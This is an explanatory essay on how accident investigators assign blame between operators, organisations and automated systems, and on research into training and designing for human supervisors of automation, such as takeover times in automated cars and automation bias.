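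Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, contrasts two views of operators' mistakes. In what he calls the old view, human error causes accidents, so the investigator looks for wrong decisions and bad judgments. In the new view, error is a symptom of deeper trouble, so the investigator tries to find out why the person's actions made sense at the time. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, took the new view when the board discussed the collision of an airliner and a helicopter over Washington. She said that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence" (Australian Aviation, *Washington mid-air collision was ‘100% preventable’, NTSB says*), and pointed to a helicopter route that left, at best, 75 feet of vertical separation from civilian aircraft.

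The new view is a good starting point for an inquiry but weaker as a conclusion, because almost any action made some sense to the person who did it.

### Where the inquiry stops

Suppose a fast ferry hits a breakwater while entering a harbour. The mate steering it had moved from a slower ferry six weeks earlier.

| Question | Answer | Finding if the inquiry stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the ferry hit the breakwater? | The mate began the turn too late | Operator error |
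| Why did he begin it late? | He turned at the buoy he had used for years on the slower ferry | Negative transfer |
| Why did he still have that habit? | His conversion course never practised this harbour | Training deficiency |
| Why not? | The company had cut the course from ten days to five | Management failure |
| Why could it do that? | The regulator checked the syllabus but not the practice | Weak regulation |

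Every answer is true, so investigators can't choose between the findings on the facts alone. Those who stop at the first row will probably recommend a reminder to keep a better lookout, while those who stop at the third will ask for practice in the harbour. Investigators could also have asked about the navigation display. If it could have warned the mate that a turn was due, the accident was partly a failure of design.

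Comparing operators who had the same training helps distinguish operator error from a training deficiency. Suppose a ferry crashed after its mate turned late, and 30 other mates took the same course. If 29 of them turn on time, this mate was unusual, and the reason may lie with him. If ten of them regularly turn late without crashing, the course is a much better explanation. Investigators who examine only the ferry that crashed can't tell these situations apart.

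The instructions investigators follow also affect where they stop looking for causes. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg and colleagues examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight treated an accident as the result of a complex but linear chain, and they directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information. The causes investigators find reflect these assumptions, and each cause tends to become a specific problem to fix. The study didn't compare investigators using different manuals on the same accident, so it doesn't show how much their findings would have differed.

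Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 Swedish investigators from several industries. Many inquiries stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which somebody already had a remedy. This is sensible for a body with a limited budget, but it favours familiar remedies. A company that already runs a conversion course can easily add a day to it, so "training deficiency" is a convenient place to stop. "Operator error" is similarly convenient for a company that only wants to issue a reminder.

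Equipment logs can also lead investigators to blame operators for design errors. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on errors in entering numbers, gives the example of a badly designed device that mishandles a user's correction and then logs the wrong value as the user's instruction. A supervisor of automation faces the same risk if the log records that he approved an action but not what the screen showed him.

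### Counting causes in accident reports

Safety researchers often claim that investigators stop once they find somebody to blame. Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, tested this on all 114 major accident reports that the NTSB adopted from 1996 to 2004. Working separately, they each split every statement of cause into single items and sorted these into nine categories. They then combined the categories into individuals, organisations, equipment and other.

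Organisational causes made up about half of the total (49% and 50% in the two codings) and individual causes just under a third, whereas human error is usually said to account for 75–80% of accidents. A range in the table means the two coders disagreed.

| Type of accident | Reports | Individual causes but no organisational ones | Organisational causes but no individual ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 9 | 7–8 |
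| Rail | 28 | 3–5 | 7–9 |
| Highway | 21 | 0 | 3–4 |
| Marine | 16 | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| Pipeline | 11 | 0 | 5–8 |
| Hazardous materials | 8 | 0 | 4–5 |
| All | 114 | 15–16 | 33–40 |

For the major accidents that the NTSB investigates in depth, Holloway and Johnson's findings are good evidence against the claim that investigators stop at the operator. Aviation is a partial exception, since nearly a third of its reports name individuals but no organisation. The study left out the NTSB's short accident briefs, which involve less investigation and so might give the operator as the only cause. Both men had reached the same conclusion in earlier papers, which could have biased them, but they counted doubtful items as human error, which worked against that conclusion.

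The study counted how often the board mentioned each cause, not how much weight the board gave it. In the highway reports, human error made up 43–45% of the probable causes but only 17–22% of the contributing factors. Companies and regulators made up 34–39% of the probable causes and about half of the contributing factors. Someone who reads only the probable cause will therefore think the board blames individuals more than it does.

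Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)* describes complaints that the NTSB's probable cause for the 1997 crash of a Korean Air jet on Guam simply blamed the crew. It cited the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and his colleagues' failure to check him. But the NTSB also listed contributing factors, including the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training. Holloway and Johnson included this report in their sample, where the airline's part counts as an organisational cause.

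Pilots' unions have made similar complaints about other reports. The president of the US Air Line Pilots Association, quoted in FlightGlobal's *Association says safety board overlooks human factors*, accused the NTSB of taking "the easy route of citing 'crew error'". He was right that "the crew failed to prevent the accident" is true of nearly every crash, though his union has an interest in where blame falls.

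Holden (2009) reached a gloomier conclusion than Holloway and Johnson. According to *People or systems*, safety experts have largely given up theories that put the burden on individuals, and students now learn that accidents have many interacting causes, yet approaches centred on the person still prevail in safety management. Both conclusions could be right, because a federal board with a year to spend on one accident may trace it to the company, while a manager dealing with a minor incident before the next shift talks to the operator.

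Holloway and Johnson had no separate category for training, so they would usually have counted a poor course under the company. Their figures can't show how often investigators blame conversion training. They could also code only what investigators chose to write. If a report on the ferry accident gives only the late turn as a cause, coders will count one human error and no organisational cause, however bad the course was.

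### Judging an action after its outcome

Everybody who assigns blame after an accident knows how it ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested the effect of this knowledge in 1975. Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance. Those who were told that the British had won gave it about 57%, though they had to answer from the description alone. Knowing the outcome had changed their estimate, an effect called hindsight bias, and they were largely unaware of it.

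Experts also judge the same action more harshly when the outcome is worse. In a 1991 experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 112 anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate by 31 percentage points.

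After a crash, hindsight bias probably makes a missed warning, a thin training course and a design that relies on a single sensor all look worse. It may affect judgments of the operator most, because the operator's mistake comes last and an investigator can easily imagine it going differently. A different training course is harder to imagine, because the investigator would have to work out what the trainers would have left out to make room.

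### When a person and a machine both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people assign blame when a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One drove, and the other, a supervisor, was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each from 0 to 100 on how blameworthy they were and how far they had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

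In one story, the main driver steered correctly and the supervisor intervened wrongly. Participants put nearly all the blame on the supervisor, at 81 to 87 points in the first study, and it made little difference whether the supervisor was human. In the other story, the main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the supervisor did nothing, so both had failed. The first study gave these average ratings:

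| Main driver | Supervisor | Blame on the main driver | Blame on the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |

A machine that drove badly got 11 points less blame when a person supervised it than when another machine did. The human supervisor got about the same blame whether a person or a machine was driving. Doubts about the machine's ability don't explain the 11-point difference, since in an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent.

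Awad and colleagues repeated the comparison in four more studies. The effect was in the same direction in all of them, but its size varied a great deal.

| Study | Participants compared | What they read | Extra blame on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description | 17 points |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17 points |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 4 points |
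| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 11 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | A realistic newspaper article | 3 points |

The fifth study is the best guide to public opinion, and its effect is less than a sixth of the one in the first. The gap between the last two studies, which used the same kind of article, is unlikely to be due to chance, so the earlier volunteers may have differed from the public. The effect in the dilemma study is also fragile, since the 2018 version reported none and it appeared only after the researchers simplified the analysis. A gap of three points on a scale of 100 is real but small, and the fifth study only modestly supports the warning by Awad and colleagues that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly.

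The participants also blamed people who had no control. In the second study, the person riding in a fully automated car got an average of 33 points when the car failed to avoid a pedestrian. But the stories left out how long the supervisor had to react and what training they had received. Participants could not blame a training course in any version, so the experiments compare the operator only with the design.

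In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They found against the radiologist more often when an AI system had spotted the abnormality than when it had missed it too. Supervisors can therefore expect extra blame for overruling a machine that turns out to be right. This gives them a reason to accept its advice, which is a poor incentive if their job is to catch its mistakes.

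### The supervisor who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This happens because control has spread across designers, managers and software, while people still blame whoever was at the controls.

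One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators cut the flow of cooling water because they thought a valve had closed. The light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. In both cases, public accounts focused largely on the operators' mistakes, although the design had put them in a situation they could hardly understand.

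Elish's argument explains how companies can benefit from keeping a human supervisor who has little control. It also fits the Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado. But she chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The 737 MAX is a counterexample, since the Ethiopian investigators blamed its software alone. Experiments by Awad and colleagues support half of her argument, because they found that having a human supervisor takes some blame off the machine but hardly raises the human's own blame rating.

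Her argument matters most where supervisors have the least time to act. A supervisor with a minute to act and a clear display has some control, and it is reasonable to ask how he used it. If the software finishes before anyone can react, a rule that makes him responsible for each action blames him for harm he had no means of preventing.

### The case for individual responsibility

Some accidents do follow from plain neglect. In 2002 a bus ran off a motorway near Victor, New York, because the driver had fallen asleep. The NTSB statement quoted by Holloway and Johnson gives the cause as his "deliberate failure to obtain adequate rest" while off duty. A conversion course would have taught him nothing new about the need for rest. But the board also cited a second driver, who had done nothing to stop an exhausted colleague from driving, and the companies that should have supervised them both.

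Flying's *The Human Factor* argues more broadly that safety bodies should not treat every accident as a weakness in the system. The writer lists a pilot who flies low over a friend's house, a captain who takes a large ship close to an island at high speed, a train engineer at twice the permitted speed and teenagers racing in a city street, and argues that none of them needed training on the danger. This is persuasive about the teenagers, but the train is a bad example because the engineer may have lost track of where he was, as in the two derailments.

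Holding operators responsible could also keep them careful. The best evidence comes from a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which students worked with an automated aid that sometimes gave bad advice. Those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. The students did not face prosecution, though. That threat might also make people more careful, but it gives them a reason to hide mistakes or, like the Spanish driver, to refuse to talk to safety investigators.

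A threat can improve only behaviour that a person controls. It may persuade a test driver to leave her phone in her bag, but it is much less likely to keep her alert through the third hour of watching a car that has made no mistakes.

### Just culture

Just culture is meant to encourage honest reporting while still holding individuals responsible. As defined in the EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents, it means that front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions in line with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Many organisations add a middle category for people who have drifted into a habit without seeing its risk, and coach them instead of punishing them.

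The reference to training matters especially for people who have just moved to a new system. If a company gave its pilots a two-hour computer course, the fair comparison is with other pilots who took that course. A poor conversion course therefore excuses more mistakes and shifts responsibility towards whoever designed it. Long experience, like the Spanish driver's, does the opposite, though it doesn't settle whether a two-minute lapse was negligence.

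James Reason recommended a substitution test for hard cases. Investigators ask whether other people with the same skills and training would probably have done the same in that situation. The test would protect the ferry's mate from blame if a third of his colleagues also turned late. But investigators usually know the outcome, so hindsight can make them too confident that a colleague would have coped. They could reduce this bias by putting colleagues through the situation in a simulator without telling them how it ended.

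Violations that are common practice are harder to judge. If most test drivers glance at their phones, the test seems to excuse them all, even though the rule is clear and they all know it. The better conclusion is that the company has a supervision problem, which punishing the one unlucky driver won't solve.

It also matters who decides whether an operator was reckless or made an honest mistake. A manager who calls an operator reckless may be protecting a budget or a design that he approved. Prosecutors don't have to follow a company's policy, so an airline that promises not to dismiss a pilot for an honest mistake can't guarantee that he won't be convicted for it.

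### How the law divides responsibility

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some of the responsibility for a self-driving car before any accident happens. A car counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it, and a company, the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the authorised system is driving, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

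The protection ends once the car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out, so the time budget is a legal deadline as well as a practical one. If regulators accept a period that suits the average driver, slower drivers will become criminally responsible for the car before they understand what it is doing. A 2018 law already requires the insurer to pay injured people first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, as railway and aviation investigators do.

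None of this helps a driver supervising a driver-assistance system, because the law still treats them as the driver, however much of the steering the car does. The Act does make it an offence to market such a system as self-driving, which addresses one reason people trust it too much. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026 and put the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

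American courts mostly divide responsibility after a crash. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system when he dropped his phone and looked for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla argued that only McGee was to blame, because he was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control.

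The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla said it would appeal, and a higher court can change or cancel the award.

An early American scheme for analysing aircraft accidents assigned each cause a percentage. Investigators stopped doing this long ago, and modern safety boards list causes without weighing them so exactly. A jury, however, has to put numbers on fault to decide how much each party owes. The Florida jurors gave most of the fault to the driver, McGee, which fits the findings of Awad and colleagues. They assigned a third to Tesla, which owed about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

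## Laboratory experiments on preparing people to supervise automation

Psychologists were studying why people stop watching automated systems, and what training or design can do about it, decades before the Florida crash. Much of their work takes up an argument Bainbridge (1983) made in *Ironies of Automation* about the people who supervise automated industrial plants.

### Bainbridge's argument

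Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, and also has to notice when the automation fails and take over. By then something is wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual, yet has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand.

Some of the lost skill is physical. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-judged adjustments. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner and have trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own adjustments.

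Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge compares unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. She also suspected that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire. A supervisor who has not been controlling the process also lacks a detailed picture of its current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who must act at once cannot do this.

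Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She also argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, that person has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept.

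Her remedies depend on how fast a process can fail. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response can be built and failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For somewhat slower failures, operators can rehearse a response on a realistic simulator until they can do it without thinking. To keep up their skills, they could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

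The paper is five pages long and mostly argument. Later researchers tested parts of it.

### Which skills fade

Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures.

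Bainbridge was more right about knowledge than about hand control, at least for pilots. This matters for training, because an hour of hand-flying with the map switched on practises hand control, which lasts, but not the thinking skills that fade. However, the researchers didn't test the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so they inferred the fading rather than measured it. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the thinking tasks. Mind-wandering may have caused the decline, but pilots who were already weaker may also have found it harder to stay interested.

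Casner and Schooler (2015) studied how airline pilots monitor during routine work. Unlike volunteers in classic laboratory studies, the pilots did not get steadily worse over a long watch. They missed things when other tasks interrupted them. When nothing interrupted them, they daydreamed a great deal, often choosing moments when it would do little harm, but when no such moment came they daydreamed anyway and missed things. These were trained professionals who knew that monitoring was part of their job, so more instruction on vigilance would probably have added little.

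### Being out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested what happens when automation stops working. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations using stored rules. When the system failed, they were slower to make decisions by themselves, and this went along with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness fell mainly because people had gone from actively working through information to passively receiving it. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

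Automation can collect information, analyse it, recommend an action or carry the action out, and the degree of automation rises as it does more of these. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance and lowered workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and had less situation awareness. These costs were most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing the situation to choosing what to do.

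Johnson (2025) still treats this trade-off as the starting point for designing industrial systems. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes the same problem developing over time, with supervisors becoming less aware of what a system is doing and less able to take over as engineers make it more reliable. If so, an upgrade that makes failures rarer can make the remaining ones more dangerous.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but recovered worse if it then failed. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some worked by hand, while others had an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also recommended repairs, or one that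 carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. Every aid improved performance, but only the most automated one caused trouble when students had to go back to working by hand. Leaving the manual steps to students therefore protected their ability to do them, but students failed to check the diagnoses properly whichever aid they had.

An earlier experiment, which Manzey and colleagues describe, suggests the opposite. People whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better after it failed completely than people whose aid waited for them to act. But the veto had a time limit and practice effects were strong, so this is weak evidence for preferring a veto.

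Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, because complex systems are different in kind from simple ones and their behavior is hard to foresee. In their own studies of operators in a nuclear control-room simulator, they had not found the expected trade-off. The objection is serious, since students who learned a task last week have no expertise to lose. It doesn't show that supervising is easy, but it does mean the size of the effect in a laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a power station.

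Research on drivers is similarly mixed. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who did other things while the car drove itself became less aware than people driving by hand, but that automation could improve awareness when researchers told drivers to look for objects around them. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes conflicting earlier results on whether drivers of partly automated cars look away from the road more. Drivers' awareness seems to depend as much on how they use the attention that automation frees up as on the automation itself.

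### How long drivers take to resume control

Takeover time runs from the moment the car asks for help, or the moment a hazard appears, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Their mean was 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres in that time.

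Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread comes from differences in urgency. In one experiment, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds, while drivers given a 60-second countdown in another took almost 20 seconds. Drivers who have time use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat, so a long takeover time isn't necessarily a bad sign.

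Zhang and colleagues also estimated what lengthens takeovers. Their baseline was an urgent situation in a car that did not require the driver to watch the road. The driver was doing a visual task, such as reading, without holding a device, and the takeover request included a sound. Each of the other rows changes one of these conditions.

| Situation | Estimated mean takeover time | Distance at 130 km/h |
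|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 78 m |
| Driver has to watch the road throughout | 1.62 s | 58 m |
| Request also includes vibration | 1.80 s | 65 m |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 s | 70 m |
| Driver must allow for other traffic | 2.58 s | 93 m |
| Request has no sound | 2.66 s | 96 m |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s | 98 m |
| Little urgency | 3.43 s | 124 m |

These estimates come from a statistical model, and some are uncertain. In the model, holding a device slows drivers by 0.56 seconds, but experiments that directly compared drivers with and without a device found an average slowdown of 1.33 seconds. Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but take over more cautiously and promptly.

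A few extra seconds of warning can determine whether a car stops in time. Braking at 7 m/s² from 130 km/h takes about 93 metres. A driver warned seven seconds before reaching an obstacle has 253 metres, which leaves about 60 metres to spare after an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. With four seconds' warning, the same driver has 144 metres and hits the obstacle at about 92 km/h, unless they can steer around it. This calculation uses the same takeover time for both warnings, although drivers hurry more when they have less time. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' review tested both warnings at 130 km/h, and its results favoured seven seconds.

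Average takeover times also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which older drivers in dense traffic had seven seconds' warning and took over in 3.41 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.39 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, the lopsided shape typical of reaction times, about one driver in 50 would not have acted within the seven seconds. Studies can easily miss these people, because a driver who never reacts has no takeover time to include in the average.

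Nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators. On real roads, average times for 1,143 takeovers at four companies testing automated cars ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. These times don't show that ordinary drivers would take over faster in real cars than in simulators, because test drivers are paid to watch and probably chose to make many of these takeovers themselves.

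Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions where the car did not ask the driver to take over. The figures are therefore a much better guide to how people respond to a request than to how they notice a silent failure, as the operator in Tempe had to.

### Hands on the wheel

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete at the first physical sign, such as the driver's hands returning to the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition. The time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes between situations, which suggests that the movement is largely a reflex. Deciding how to steer takes thought, and it takes longer in complicated situations.

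Meeting even the stricter definition doesn't show that the driver understands the situation, since a startled person can easily turn the wheel by two degrees. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found fast but dangerous takeovers, with violent braking or steering, when drivers were busy or had little time. Another study in the review by Liang and colleagues found that drivers with seven seconds' warning still had poor situation awareness.

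Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested 57 drivers in a simulator. On each of nine short trips, the car signalled the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have reached a crash ahead. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive movements. How well they handled the car afterwards depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what a driver can manage and what the situation demands.

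This suggests that training people only to grab the wheel quickly would improve the less important part of the takeover. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the drivers rated their own awareness and ability after each takeover, and those who had just done well may have rated themselves highly for that reason. The eye-tracking measures are less open to this problem.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers faced either a pedestrian or a crash that blocked the road. They took longer to deal with the pedestrian and varied more in how they did it. The type of hazard made more difference than whether they were talking or doing a memory task. A course that always uses a stationary crashed car would therefore leave out the harder case.

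### Training with an aid that makes mistakes

People who have never seen an automated aid fail tend to believe what it reports. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether showing trainees some failures would make them more careful. They used an earlier version of the life-support simulation with 24 participants. Whenever something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, named the fault and suggested what to do. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others saw only correct ones. Later, the aid gave all of them a wrong diagnosis.

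Participants had to open the relevant readings on the screen to verify a diagnosis, so the researchers could measure checking directly. Those who had encountered failures during training checked more thoroughly. Manzey and colleagues reported that 21% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and most of these had not checked it properly. Only a minority of the participants who had looked at all the necessary readings made this mistake.

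The training made people check more, and people who checked made fewer mistakes, but it is less certain that the training itself prevented mistakes. The 21% who made the mistake were five of the 24 participants. If the two groups were the same size, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five were in the group that had never seen a failure. In a related experiment the same year, 75% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, so the rate depends heavily on the details of the task.

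In the second 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a failure changed people's reliance on the aid more than a period of good performance did, so trainers may need only a few well-chosen failures. But Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often to keep them alert. She cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

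People give up checking because it takes time. In the 2012 simulation, verifying a diagnosis usually meant opening two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. If each check takes 30 seconds and the aid is wrong once in a thousand cases, the operator spends more than eight hours checking for every mistake caught. That time is well justified if a mistake would kill someone, but the operator will experience it as eight hours in which checking made no difference.

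Manzey and colleagues think that trust keeps adapting to experience. If they are right, the caution people learn in a course should wear off during a long run of correct advice, and employers would have to repeat the exposure. An experiment with students over a few sessions can't show how often they would need to. Researchers would have to train working operators, leave them with a reliable system for six months or a year, and then have it give a wrong diagnosis.

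More checking would not remove every mistake either. Some participants in the 2012 experiments opened the readings that contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Some had consciously given the contradictory information less weight, while others seemed to look without taking it in, like Bainbridge's operators copying down numbers. In a 2001 simulator study that Manzey and colleagues describe, experienced pilots also followed wrong advice about ice on their aircraft even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They did worse with an aid that recommended an action than with one that only reported where the ice was.

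### Practising the takeover

Practice also makes takeovers faster. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about one second sooner the second time than the first, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that second. Some of this gain probably comes from expectation rather than skill. Someone who has just had one request is more likely to expect another, and drivers who could predict a request, for instance because requests came at regular intervals, were about half a second faster than those who could not. The half-second estimate is rough because it comes from no more than five studies.

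Practice also affects how to read the other figures. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the averages describe drivers who had recently taken over control. The 57 drivers in the 2025 experiment had a practice drive first, and each request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after a trip began. A real driver may get their first request after two hours on the motorway and months after buying the car.

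Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017) tested preparation more directly in a driving simulator. Four groups received a description of takeover requests, practical experience of them, both, or neither, and then all faced two takeover situations. Preparation helped more in the first than in the second, presumably because by then even the unprepared drivers had been through one takeover. The result is still useful because the first real takeover may matter most.

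Preparation also changed trust. Drivers with no preparation trusted the system most, both before and after using it, and trust rose in every group with use. As in the life-support experiments, people who had only seen the automation working were the most inclined to rely on it. Because both takeovers were part of the same study, the results don't show whether a demonstration at a car dealership would still help the buyer a year later.

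### Training compared with changes to the system

Designers can gain as much time as trainers, and often more cheaply. Zhang and colleagues' comparisons put several approaches on the same scale.

| Change | Average time saved | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s | 51 m |
| No device in the driver's hands | 1.33 s | 48 m |
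| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s | 36 m |
| A request of any kind, compared with none | 0.58 s | 21 m |
| No visual task, when the driver's hands are free | 0.29 s | 10 m |

The figure for sound and vibration comes from five studies or fewer. The savings also can't simply be added up, because a driver can't save more time than they were taking. But a sound works the first time, and drivers don't forget it. Zhang and colleagues still recommend putting more effort into preparing and training drivers than into inventing new kinds of request. That is sensible for cars that already have an audible request, because refining it further seems to add little.

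An earlier request helps too, although drivers use up part of the extra time. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning took over after 2.10 seconds on average, leaving 2.90 seconds. Those with seven seconds' warning took over after 2.89 seconds, leaving 4.11, a gain of about 1.2 seconds. Researchers in the reviewed studies recommended an average of about six seconds beyond the takeover time. With an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, a car travelling at 130 km/h would therefore have to recognise its limits about 310 metres ahead, which is possible only with better sensors or information from other vehicles.

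Giving people back some of the work can improve their monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had volunteers do several flying tasks in a simulator while watching an automated engine monitor, in three sessions of 30 minutes. During the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at noticing when the automation missed a problem. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more failures than people who had only watched. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a short spell of manual control in each shift, though she proposed it mainly to preserve skill. The experiment followed people for only 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it doesn't show how often an operator would need one during an eight-hour shift.

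Designers can also leave the last step to a person permanently. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots, who either released the weapon themselves or left that to the computer too. Pilots who kept the final decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task. This arrangement makes sense only where the decision can wait for a person.

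Another option is to track the driver's eyes with cameras, and Azimi and colleagues describe systems that can detect when a driver looks away from the road. This could have warned the operator in Tempe. It would have helped Casner and Schooler's pilots less, because a person can daydream while looking straight ahead. Sensors for heart rate or brain activity might detect daydreaming, but Liang and colleagues describe measurements of a driver's mental state as still emerging and prone to interference. None of these experiments compared attention monitoring with training, so they don't show which would prevent more accidents for the same money.

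Training seems most useful for teaching people what a system can't do, speeding up their first takeover and getting them to check the system's advice. The experiments give little reason to think training can keep someone alert through hours of uneventful watching. Ten minutes of real work helped the volunteers in the 1996 experiment, and having two people share the job might also help, but these are changes to the job rather than training.

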